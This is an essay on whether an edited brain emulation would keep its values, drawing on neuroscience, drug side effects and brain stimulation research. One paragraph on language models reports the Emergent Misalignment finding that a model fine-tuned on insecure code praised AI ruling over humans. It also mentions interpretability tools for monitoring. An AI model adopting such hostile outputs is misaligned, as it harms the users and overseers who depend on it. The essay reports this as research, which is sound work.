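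The findings of localised and widespread value signals may both be right. According to *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a review of research on food choice, the ventromedial prefrontal and medial orbitofrontal cortex carry a common value signal that allows different kinds of options to be compared, while signals for an option's separate attributes occur throughout the brain.

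For Anna, this means that the brain region where she can observe a value may not be the one that determines it. Suppose she monitors her ventromedial prefrontal cortex while deciding whether to visit Ben in hospital, and sees the activity jump. That activity is the result of a valuation. It may be high for Ben, when it would be low for a stranger, because of her memories of him or how strongly other people's distress affects her, and those depend on circuitry elsewhere. By altering that circuitry, an engineer could change how the prefrontal region responds to Ben without touching the region itself.

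### Many settings, one behaviour

Very different settings can produce the same behaviour, so loyal people's circuitry may not have anything recognisable in common that would help Anna. In the classic demonstration, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) modelled a small circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters, simplifying it to three cells and seven synapses. They simulated every combination of five or six variants of each cell and five or six strengths for each synapse, more than 20 million circuits in all. About 450,000 of them produced a rhythm within the range found in real lobsters.

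Those successful circuits could differ greatly in their internal settings, a property neuroscientists call degeneracy. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* notes that recordings from real animals confirm it, because their rhythms match although their circuits differ. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a later group of modellers kept only circuits whose timing closely matched that of the real animals. Seven of the 15 settings still ranged over more than 94 percent of the values the modellers allowed.

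A simple example shows why this makes single settings hard to interpret. Suppose a behaviour appears only when the product of two settings is 12. Settings of 3 and 4 produce it, and so do 2 and 6. Someone who finds that the first setting is 3 has learned very little until they also know the second setting and that the two are multiplied. In a human brain, a behaviour could depend on a very large number of settings, and nobody has written down the formula that combines them.

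Degeneracy would probably stop Anna from using a general atlas in which a certain pattern of connections means loyalty. But it is less of a problem for her than for a neuroscientist who sees only the brain's activity. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that many different circuits can produce the same activity, so the neuroscientist cannot work back from the activity to the circuit. Anna already has the circuit, so she can run it and see what it does without knowing how many other circuits would do the same.

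Degeneracy may even help her a little, since it implies that an engineer could alter many of her settings and leave her just as loyal. But circuits that behave alike under ordinary conditions can behave differently under unusual ones. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* gives the example of extreme temperatures, which disrupt the stomach circuits of different animals in different ways.

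### Neurons that respond to combinations

Neurons in much of the prefrontal cortex respond to combinations of things, a property called mixed selectivity, so Anna may not find particular neurons dedicated to representing her friendship with Ben. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two objects in order and then either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. Many neurons responded to a particular object in a particular position during one version of the task, but had no simple preference for any of the three. The researchers could still work out the object, the position and the task version from the activity of the whole population, even after removing each neuron's overall preference for the one they were decoding.

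Mixing of this sort lets later neurons draw distinctions they otherwise couldn't. Let f be 1 if a person is a friend and 0 otherwise, and let t be 1 if the person is in trouble and 0 otherwise. Suppose a later neuron fires if the weighted sum of its inputs is high enough, and it has to fire only when exactly one of f and t is 1. Weights on f and t alone can't achieve this, because if each input is enough to make the neuron fire, both together will be too. But if another neuron responds only to friends in trouble, its activity is f × t, and the sum f + t − 2ft gives the right answer in all four cases. More varied mixtures allow more distinctions. Rigotti and colleagues found that this variety collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the animals were relying on it.

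If Anna's loyalty exists in such mixtures, the cells involved also take part in many other things, and she could not fence them off without fencing off much of her thinking. But not every region works this way. Junya Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) found that neurons in rats' orbitofrontal cortex fell into distinct groups, each tracking a single quantity, such as how confident the rat was in its decision. The cells that projected to the striatum mostly tracked overall value. This is encouraging for locating value signals, but the groups correspond to general ingredients of a decision. A group of cells that tracks how much Anna wants something would presumably respond to food as well as to Ben.

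### Testing neuroscience on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists' methods are hard to check on a brain because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) instead applied them to a machine that engineers understand completely, the processor from the Atari video game system. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections, accurately enough for a simulated copy to run the original games. Jonas and Kording used three of these games as the chip's "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Like Anna, they could read and change any part of the simulated chip.

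An existing algorithm sorted some of a microprocessor's transistors into types according to how they were wired together, and a few of the types matched real roles, such as holding a stored value. But the chip physically has only one type of transistor, and the sorting did not explain how the processor works.

They then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining few hundred mattered for some games and not for others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game needed and another did not, so a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is not specialized for that game. A researcher who found the same pattern in an animal might wrongly conclude that some cells were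 dedicated to a single behavior.

Other methods were just as easy to misread. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as neurons respond to light, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in parts of the chip showed rhythms resembling brain waves, but these were only by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence correctly showed that the registers, where the chip keeps numbers it is working on, affect the accumulator, where it collects results, but missed that the accumulator also affects the registers. Analysis of all the transistors together did pick out the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods produced the explanation an engineering student learns, in which the processor fetches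 an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers through an adder and stores the result.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" accepts that brains differ from processors in many ways and that scientists should be wary of generalising. Its experiments recorded only the start of each game, and it says that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip could have been made to repeat a single operation. An emulation could run cleaner tests of that kind on copies of itself. But most of the differences make the chip easier to understand than a brain, since it is tiny, deterministic and built from only one kind of part. The Donkey Kong transistor shows how Anna could be misled. If she switched off one neuron in a copy of herself and the copy lost interest in Ben, that neuron might be part of her loyalty or part of her ability to remember faces.

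The experiment also supports Robin Hanson's claim that engineers could port a brain without understanding it. The wiring diagram was enough to build a working copy of the chip, even though analyzing the same diagram explained very little.

### What brain maps have predicted so far

Brain mapping has become far cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that tracing a neuron and its connections cost about $16,500 for the first roundworm map and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, tracing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Several adult fruit fly maps are now complete, including one that covers a male's whole central nervous system, and researchers have begun to use such maps to test how much behaviour they can predict from wiring.

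Models built from the fly's wiring have worked surprisingly well in some cases. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned a map of more than 100,000 neurons into a simple model in which every cell follows the same rule and only the connections and the type of signal differ. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the cells that extend the fly's mouthparts. They also used the model to predict which other neurons are involved in feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of these predictions. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) predicted how dozens of types of cell in the fly's visual system respond to movement, but they could not do this from the wiring alone and had to train their model to detect motion. They needed to know what the circuit was for before they could use the map to work out how it worked. Someone searching for an unknown value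 would not have that information.

The best example of researchers locating something like a preference also comes from flies. Each smell activates a small share of about 2,000 cells in a brain structure called the mushroom body. These cells connect to output cells that make the fly more likely to approach or avoid the smell. If a shock accompanies a smell, dopamine weakens the connections from the active cells to outputs that favour approach, and the fly then avoids that smell. Yoshinori Aso and colleagues (2014) mapped this structure cell type by cell type, so biologists can now identify the synapses that store a fly's dislike of a smell. But finding them took years of experiments on living flies as well as anatomy. The preference is also very simple, and only a means of avoiding shocks.

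Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986. Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated its neurons one by one and measured how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. Signals did not travel as the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also communicate through chemicals that drift between cells without a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models of the worm reproduce specific behaviours, but that most brain models still leave out neuromodulators, the class of chemicals that includes dopamine. This omission is a serious gap for anyone interested in values.

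The MICrONS project (2025) combined a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with recordings from the same animal. It found that neurons with similar responses to images are more likely to connect, and a model trained on the recorded activity predicted responses to new videos. These results are about vision and provide little evidence about what the mouse wants. Zanichelli and colleagues add that many different settings of a model often fit passive recordings equally well, and they recommend disturbing circuits to tell those settings apart.

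*Everything and More*, an article in The Journal of Philosophy, suggests that beliefs may consist in the role a state plays, which a copy of the connections could reproduce, but that this is much less clear for conscious experience and motivation, which may depend on finer chemical detail. If so, a copy made from wiring alone might think like Anna but care about different things. A successful emulation would have to include whatever detail matters, which would make Anna's file even longer than a wiring diagram and no easier to interpret.

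### A comparison with artificial networks

Researchers can read every parameter of a large language model, a complicated mind-like system, and record all of its activity, but they still struggle to explain it. Over the year to December 2026, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic shifted its main focus away from fully decomposing models into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are already useful for monitoring, though not reliable enough to be the main defence. The leading explanation for the difficulty has been superposition, the idea that networks short of space pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. As a working hypothesis, he estimates that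 roughly 90 percent of neurons in one modern model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Researchers can also find structure that is not there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are random. Their title refers to a 2009 brain scan in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish.

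Even if Cammarata is right about individual neurons, knowing each one's job may not reveal what a model will do after a change. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, including praise for the idea of AI ruling over humans. This did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. The code was the same, so its apparent purpose must have made the difference. Nobody had predicted the result by inspecting the parameters.

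Brains are probably harder to analyse overall than language models, because they have chemical signals and continual learning that these models lack. Two other differences may favour brains. Someone editing an emulation might change only one region, whereas training can adjust all of a language model's parameters at once. Evolution also gave brains separate structures for hunger, thirst and fear, including parts of the hypothalamus, which may make some human motives easier to locate than anything comparable in a model that learned mostly from text.

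### Searching the file by experiment

Anna's best approach would be to experiment on copies of herself, leaving aside the ethics of making them. Testing connections one at a time would be slow, since a human brain has roughly 100 trillion of them. It would also miss cases where one connection takes over when another fails, so she would have to test pairs too. A human brain's connections form about 5 × 10²⁷ pairs, compared with about 6 million for the microprocessor's 3,510 transistors.

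Anna could instead use derivatives. Let p be the probability that she visits Ben when she hears that he is in hospital, and let θᵢ be the strength of connection i. The derivative ∂p/∂θᵢ measures how sensitive p is to a very small change in that connection. AI developers routinely calculate such derivatives for every parameter of a network at once using automatic differentiation, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer brain simulation software supports it. If the technique worked on a whole emulation, Anna could rank every connection by its influence on that one decision without running trillions of tests.

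This would be much more than any living person can learn about their own loyalty, but it would not locate that loyalty. The derivatives describe the effects of tiny changes, and a large edit may have quite different effects. They also become unreliable over long stretches of activity if small disturbances grow, as they often do in complicated systems. And the list would include connections in Anna's auditory cortex, because she cannot visit Ben if she fails to understand the phone call. To separate caring from hearing, she would have to compare many situations, including hearing the same news about a stranger and reading about Ben instead. Comparing more situations would help her narrow the list further.

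However, she would have to choose those situations herself and decide what a loyal person would do in each. Her search for the circuitry would therefore depend on her ability to recognise loyal behaviour, and she could find only the parts of her loyalty that she had thought to test.

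## Why a change to one part of a brain alters others

Suppose Anna gives up looking for her loyalty to Ben and instead edits something that seems unrelated, such as her working memory. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a 2009 essay that such a change is riskier than it sounds, because the parts of a brain depend on one another.

### Parts that evolved together

Yudkowsky argues that the other parts of the brain shaped each part's evolution, much as climate and predators did. Variants that worked badly with the other parts tended to die out, so the parts people have today work well together in their current form. But evolution did not favour a memory system that would still work if the region next to it doubled in size.

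Brains tolerate some disturbance, but Yudkowsky says natural selection tests this tolerance only against disturbances that actually happen. People can lose a single neuron without harm because their ancestors lost neurons all the time. A simple solution sometimes also works under new conditions, but he sees no reason to count on that.

He adds that each change may use up tolerance that the next one needs. Suppose a circuit works as long as its total input stays between 80 and 120, and it normally receives 100. An edit that adds 8 does no harm, and neither does a second one. A third takes the total to 124, and the circuit fails, although each edit would have passed if Anna had tested it alone.

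Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, a genetic condition caused by a missing stretch of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome are often extremely sociable, and as children they may show no fear of strangers. They find spatial tasks very hard but usually talk fluently. Yudkowsky follows the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who thought that the syndrome shrinks the back of the cortex and spares the front, so that frontal signals, including some social emotions, have too much influence. If so, an engineer who enlarged someone's frontal lobes to make them cleverer might also make them indiscriminately friendly.

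Later research supports only part of this. Scans do show reduced volume in parietal areas that handle space, while some frontal areas are relatively spared. But Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues (2005) found a more specific difference when they showed people with the syndrome frightening pictures. The amygdala, a structure involved in fear, responded less than usual to threatening faces and more than usual to threatening scenes. This matches their tendency to approach strangers but often be very anxious about other things. A general excess of frontal signals would not obviously produce both. Their language is also less remarkable than Yudkowsky suggests, since they make characteristic grammatical mistakes, as one reader of the essay pointed out.

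The stretch of DNA missing in Williams syndrome contains about 25 genes and is absent from cells throughout the body, so the syndrome does not result from a change to just one part of the brain. Boaz Barak and colleagues (2019) came closer to a single edit by deleting one of these genes from certain forebrain neurons in mice. The mice became unusually sociable and had less insulation around their nerve fibres, and a drug that promotes new insulation made their behaviour more typical. Williams syndrome therefore shows that one genetic change can alter sociability, fear and spatial ability together, but it provides little evidence about what enlarging a brain region would do.

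### How far robustness and modularity help

Another reader objected that robustness is a basic feature of living things, citing the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano. Kitano defines robustness as a system's ability to keep functioning despite disturbances, and he measures it for a particular function and a particular set of disturbances. In simplified form,

R = Σ ψ(p)D(p)

where ψ(p) is the probability of disturbance p, and D(p) is the share of the function that remains afterwards.

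Suppose Anna's loyalty completely survives the loss of some neurons (D = 1), mostly survives a fever (D = 0.9), and barely survives a doubling of her working memory (D = 0.2). If 60 percent of the disturbances in her biological life are lost neurons and 40 percent are fevers, R is 0.96. If she becomes an emulation and half the disturbances are doublings of her working memory, with the rest divided as before, R falls to 0.58. It falls because her brain faces a new kind of disturbance, even though it is no more fragile than before. Kitano's definition therefore fits Yudkowsky's argument quite well.

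It also matters which function someone measures. Natural selection favoured brains that kept people alive and helped them raise children. An edit could leave Anna able to survive and raise children but still change whom she cares about.

Kitano has argued that robustness to expected disturbances often comes with fragility to unexpected ones. A modern airliner with electronic controls copes with turbulence and failed components far better than the Wright brothers' aeroplane did, but a total power failure, which would not have affected the Wrights' aeroplane, would cripple the airliner's controls. In *Violations of robustness trade-offs*, Kitano (2010) suggested that this trade-off may hold only for systems that are already close to optimal. If a design has room for improvement, a change might bring a benefit without a matching loss. Safe edits may therefore be possible, but Anna would still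 have to find them.

A third reader appealed to modularity, the division of a system into parts that work fairly independently. Surgeons can transplant kidneys even though kidneys did not evolve to be transplanted, but a kidney connects to the body through only a few vessels and a tube, and does much the same job in everyone. Some brain areas may be nearly as separate from a person's values. Damage to the visual cortex, for example, can blind people without making them stop loving their families. Chemical signals are much harder to isolate. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) describes serotonin as one of the most widely distributed chemicals in the mammalian nervous system, which makes its exact functions hard to identify. If Anna changed how her cells respond to serotonin, she would alter many brain regions at once.

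Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that speeding up every part of a brain by the same proportion ought to work. This is hard to dispute for an emulation in a virtual world that speeds up equally, since the relative timing of events stays the same. In the ordinary world, as another reader noted, a faster brain might fail to connect events that now seemed further apart. Hanson also suggested adding neurons in the same proportion everywhere, which is less certain to work. If each neuron still connected to the same share of the others, doubling the number of neurons would double each one's inputs.

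Yudkowsky also mentions Nick Bostrom's test for enhancements, which is to ask why natural mutations have not already produced them. For example, if more of the signalling chemical acetylcholine improves memory with no drawback, why don't brains already make more? Readers answered that the drawback may have been the use of energy, which was scarce for early humans, or, for bigger brains, the width of the birth canal. Neither limits software. This is a good reason to think that improvements exist, but evolution never selected for edits that preserve a person's values.

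### A movement drug that changes what people want

Some treatments for Parkinson's disease already resemble an edit that changes motives as a side effect. The disease kills dopamine-producing cells that people need for movement, and drugs called dopamine agonists compensate by stimulating dopamine receptors directly. But Varandas Rodrigues and Pereira (2026) explain in *Impulse control disorder in Parkinson’s disease* that the drugs also stimulate receptors in the mesolimbic pathways, which are involved in reward. Some patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, which doctors call impulse control disorders.

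Most of the early evidence came from case reports and small samples, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) then assessed 3,090 patients at clinics in the United States and Canada. HealthDay's *Impulse Control Disorders Common in Parkinson's Disease* reports that 17.1 percent of those taking an agonist had at least one of four disorders, compared with 6.9 percent of the others. The medical news service MDedge gave the separate rates when the researchers presented the study at a conference:

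| Disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

Boehringer Ingelheim, which makes one of the drugs, paid for part of the study. However, *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found similar rates among 470 patients in Luxembourg, with 15.4 percent of those taking agonists affected, compared with 6.9 percent of those not taking them.

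Surveys like these cannot show that the drugs caused the behaviour, because doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to these disorders anyway. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues provided better evidence by following 411 patients for about three years on average. According to the American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson’s Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018), they estimated that 52 percent of people who had ever taken an agonist would develop a disorder within five years, compared with 12 percent of those who never had. These figures are higher than the survey rates partly because they include everyone who develops a problem over the period, even those who later recover. The risk rose with the dose and length of treatment. Among 30 affected patients who stopped taking agonists, half no longer had the problem after a year.

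Parkinson's disease cannot be the whole explanation, because these drugs are also linked to impulse-control disorders in people who take them for benign pituitary tumours. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (2026) pooled studies of such patients and found that the odds of a disorder were about 2.4 times as high with the drugs as without them. The link was clear for hypersexuality but uncertain for gambling.

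It is less clear that these patients' values changed. Someone who gambles away their savings and hates doing it has gained a powerful urge, but their considered judgement may be unchanged. The neurologist Laura Boylan points out that others may not see the behaviour as a problem at all. Their case looks more like a change in values. Somewhat reassuringly, about five in six of the patients taking agonists in the 2010 survey had none of the four disorders at the time.

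### What brain stimulation does to personality

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver a weak current to a chosen area. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and experimentally for some psychiatric conditions. *Losing Meaning* lists changes some patients have reported afterwards, including alienation, impulsiveness, altered mood or libido, and "feeling like a robot". *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) mentions hypersexuality in some patients and increased apathy in others.

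Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) described an odder case, a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had always liked the Rolling Stones and Dutch-language songs without being passionate about music. Some months after his brain stimulation began, he heard Johnny Cash on the radio and from then on wanted to listen to almost nothing else. When his stimulators ran down, he went back to his old favourites. Nobody had been trying to alter his taste in music. But he was a single patient, and people's musical tastes sometimes change without stimulation.

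Frederic Gilbert and colleagues (2018) criticised ethicists for relying too heavily on such reports. They searched more than 1,500 articles and found a growing number of claims that stimulation alters personality, but very few primary studies to support them. They still considered the possible changes an important ethical concern and called for better research. The imbalance seems to have lasted. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) covered 77 texts from the previous ten years. Of these, 65 were reviews, commentaries or similar pieces, 10 were interview studies, and only 2 contained original quantitative data. Because the paper surveyed writing on ethics, it may have missed clinical trials that measured mood or impulsiveness for other reasons.

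*Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) replies that the trials Gilbert's group wants may not be able to show whether stimulation directly causes personality change. Patients often cut their dopamine medication after surgery, and that alone can make them apathetic. Relief from a long illness can also change how someone behaves at home and at work. And if ten patients become more impulsive while ten become less so, the group average may show no change.

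Gilbert seems right that researchers have measured little, but that does not show that the changes are rare. In some cases the changes reverse when the current stops, which suggests that the current caused them.

### Moral judgement after damage and drugs

Side effects can also include changes in moral judgement. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area that carries a general value signal, on both sides of the brain. Their intelligence and knowledge of social rules were largely intact, but they showed much less empathy, embarrassment and guilt than before. The researchers compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve with damage elsewhere in the brain.

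Everyone judged 50 imaginary situations. The six patients answered much as the others did when a situation raised no moral question, or when the harm was fairly impersonal, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. They also agreed with everyone else in eight cases that were more personal but that hardly anyone found difficult, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the trouble of caring for it. In 13 hard cases, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, the patients were more willing to approve of harming one person for the sake of several. Their odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. If 40 percent of healthy people approved of an action, that ratio would imply approval by about 76 percent of the patients.

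Six patients is a very small sample, but *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2018) reviews several lesion studies with the same pattern. It also reports that people with this damage tend to judge an act by its result and give little weight to the intention behind it.

Koenigs and colleagues had expected a shift in this direction, because the area is important for social emotions. The same idea predicts the wrong result in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If these patients were simply less emotional, they should accept low offers more readily, since something is better than nothing, but in an earlier study they rejected unfair offers more often than other people did. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the damage weakens concern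 for others but also makes frustration harder to control. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that the tasks also differ because players of the game win or lose real money, whereas people judging the dilemmas only say what someone ought to do.

Damage to the hippocampus, a region better known for its role in memory, can shift moral judgement the other way. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain were less willing than healthy people to approve of harming one person to save others. Skin measurements also showed that they had stronger emotional arousal. Anna might well start with the hippocampus if she wanted a better memory. The study looked at damage rather than enhancement, so it doesn't show what her edit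 would do, but it suggests that she should check her moral judgement afterwards.

Drug studies provide evidence from people without brain damage. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin. The same volunteers also took a placebo and a drug that acts on noradrenaline, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which they had taken on a given day. Siegel and Crockett report that people on citalopram were less likely to approve of harming one person to save many, but only when the harm was personal and emotionally vivid. Nearly all the effect came from volunteers who scored high on empathy. People on citalopram also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game, though the drug did not change how fair they thought the offers were.

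*Normal Human Variation* warns against reading too much into the moral judgements, since the dilemmas were imaginary and often had no generally agreed answer. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) used more realistic choices, in which volunteers could earn money by accepting electric shocks for themselves or for a stranger. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* reports that in this study a serotonin drug increased people's aversion to harm and levodopa, the standard Parkinson's drug, made them less altruistic, though doctors prescribe neither drug for these effects.

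### Tests that mislead about what a circuit does

Before editing herself, Anna could switch off part of a copy and see what changes. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) shows how she might misread the result. The researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, with 700 milliseconds between presses. Rats can still do this after losing the motor cortex on both sides of the brain. But when the researchers temporarily silenced a much smaller part of the motor cortex with a drug, the rats performed very badly. Briefly stimulating the area with light also disrupted their performance.

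The team found the discrepancy by chance, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area completely. Ten days later the rat could press the lever correctly again without having practised.

Experiments on zebra finches helped explain why. An area called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which helps generate song. When researchers silenced Nif with a drug, adult birds produced something like the babbling of young ones. When they destroyed Nif instead, the birds sang normally once they resumed singing two days later. In four birds, they recorded activity in HVC before and after destroying Nif on one side. The activity dropped immediately, then recovered over the following hours and days, along with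 the song.

Otchy and colleagues attribute the song's recovery to neurons adjusting their own sensitivity to restore their usual level of activity. Suppose a neuron in HVC needs 10 units of input to fire, and gets 7 from its neighbours and 3 from Nif. Without Nif, it stays silent. If it gradually lowers its threshold to 7, it can fire again, and the song returns because the neighbours' input already carried the pattern. The researchers call an input like Nif's "permissive", meaning that a circuit needs it to work but doesn't get essential information from it, as it would from an "instructive" input.

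If Anna silenced a region in a copy and the copy stopped caring about Ben, the region might contain part of her loyalty, or it might only provide background activity that other circuits had come to rely on. Running the copy for a few more days to see whether it recovers could help her tell which. But *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that recovery can mean either that the silenced region never mattered directly or that another region has taken over its job. The copy would recover only if the emulation included the slow processes by which neurons adjust themselves.

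The finch results partly support both Yudkowsky and his critics. The birds' song depended on HVC staying within a narrow range of activity, but HVC returned to that range without help. This makes one reader's response to Yudkowsky's essay seem sensible: make small changes years apart so that the brain can adapt. Twenty edits in an afternoon would leave no time for adaptation. But a circuit's return to its usual level of activity doesn't necessarily restore the brain's old preferences. The finches recovered their songs because the pattern was still stored in undamaged circuits.

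### Predicting side effects from past cases

A doctor can warn a Parkinson's patient that a dopamine agonist may lead to compulsive gambling, without understanding how, if there are records of enough similar patients. The first person to try a new edit to a brain emulation would have no such records. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 155 people on the drug and 155 off it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in compulsive behaviors from 6.9 to 17.1 percent. They would need about 1,100 in each group to detect the smaller rise in gambling alone, from 1.6 to 3.5 percent.

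Anna could create her own by running hundreds of edited and unedited copies through different lives. If they ran a thousand times faster than a biological brain, five years of experience would take less than two days. The copies would be better matched than any group of patients, but each would be a person whose life might be ruined. She would also have to know what to look for. Weintraub's group asked about gambling, shopping, eating and sex after doctors had reported individual patients who developed such problems. The results would not have shown a side effect that nobody had thought to ask about.

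### Predicting side effects from the circuit

Good enough knowledge of the circuit can help even the first person to try an edit. It could have given a partial warning about dopamine agonists. Parkinson's disease at first destroys more of the dopamine supply to movement circuits than to reward circuits. As early as the 1980s, some neurologists suggested that a dose large enough to correct the depleted circuits might overstimulate the healthier ones. By the late 1990s, researchers also had good evidence that dopamine signals help animals learn what is rewarding. Someone who combined these findings could have predicted trouble with reward-seeking behaviour, but not that one patient would gamble, another would shop, and most would do neither.

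The research on moral judgement supports the same conclusion. Koenigs and colleagues predicted the direction of the change in the dilemmas, and Crockett's group correctly expected that increasing serotonin would have the opposite effect. But the theory behind the first prediction was wrong about the ultimatum game until researchers added frustration to it. Anna can use circuit knowledge at this level to decide which kinds of motive to watch, but for now she can learn how often and how strongly they change only from cases.

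Yudkowsky imagined an advanced AI that could upgrade one part of a brain while adjusting the five things that depended on it and the twenty that depended on those. This would address most of his worry about changing parts that evolved together. But the AI would need a reliable list of what depends on what, and nobody has one for even a single region of the human brain.

### Twenty safe edits and a million combinations

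Suppose Anna has tested each of 20 possible edits alone and found no side effects. She has not tested any of them together. There are 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and 1,048,555 combinations of two or more edits in total (2²⁰ possible sets, minus the empty set and the 20 single edits). If each edit came in three strengths, there would be 4²⁰ possible sets, or about 1.1 trillion.

Even rare interactions add up. If each of the 190 pairs independently has a 1 percent chance of altering some value, the chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15 percent.

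Anna can avoid testing a million versions of herself by adding the edits one at a time and checking the result after each, so she tests only 20. If the fourteenth edit causes a problem, she can undo it or try to find out which of the 13 earlier edits it conflicts with. The conflict may also involve two of the earlier edits together, which adds 78 possibilities.

The million combinations are a bigger problem for anyone who relies on past cases, because if emulations choose freely from the same 20 edits, very few will choose the same set. A doctor can find thousands of people who take the same Parkinson's drug, but Anna might be the only person ever to have her combination of edits.

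The problem would be much less severe if each edit affected only a few others. If each of the 20 edits could interact with just two others, only 20 pairs would matter. With the same 1 percent risk per pair, the probability that all of them are harmless would rise to about 82 percent. The advantage grows with the number of edits. For example, 100 edits form 4,950 pairs, but only 100 would matter if each edit still interacted with just two others.

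Sparse interactions would also make past cases useful again. If edits interact only in pairs, Anna can learn how the third and seventh edits interact from anyone who has both, whatever else they have changed. If 1,000 emulations each chose about half of the edits at random, around 250 would have any given pair. And if a new edit conflicted with one of 13 earlier ones, she could find which one in about four tests by removing half of the remaining candidates at a time.

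No one knows how sparse such interactions would be in a human brain. Yeast genetics offers a rough comparison. Michael Costanzo and colleagues (2016) made more than 23 million yeast strains, each with two altered genes, and measured how well they grew. About 900,000 pairs, or 4 percent, had a combined effect that differed from what the separate changes predicted. At that rate, Anna's 190 pairs would include seven or eight interactions, though not all of them would be harmful. Elena Kuzmin and colleagues (2018) then tested groups of three genes and estimated that there were about a hundred times as many three-way interactions as two-way ones, though the three-way interactions tended to be weaker.

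Growth in yeast is very different from loyalty in a person, but one feature of the yeast results probably applies to brains too. Some genes were involved in far more interactions than others. Dopamine and serotonin may play a similar part in the brain, because they act on so many regions. An edit to Anna's colour vision and one to her sense of balance might never affect each other, but two edits that changed how her cells respond to dopamine very likely would, even if she made them at opposite ends of her brain.

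## Whether an edited mind would notice that its values had changed

Suppose two of Anna's edits do interact, and she now cares less about Ben than she did last week. She could undo the edits if she noticed the change. But she would have to notice it with her edited brain, and the edits may have altered the parts she would use to check.

Anna would notice the change and act on it only if she remembered what she used to care about, saw what she cares about now, and thought the difference mattered. If an edit distorts her memory, she may believe that she and Ben were never close. If it impairs her self-awareness, she may go on calling herself a loyal friend while ignoring his calls. Even if she remembers and sees everything correctly, she may feel that she should have cooled towards him sooner.

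Anna may notice that her values have changed and regret it, like a Parkinson's patient who hates the gambling that a drug has caused. She may instead welcome the change, or not notice it. She would want to undo the edit only if she regretted it, and she can regret it only if some of her old values survive. If she is sorry that she no longer cares about Ben, she must still want to be someone who cares about him. A more thorough edit might remove that desire too, leaving her with no reason to object.

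### The patient who chose mania

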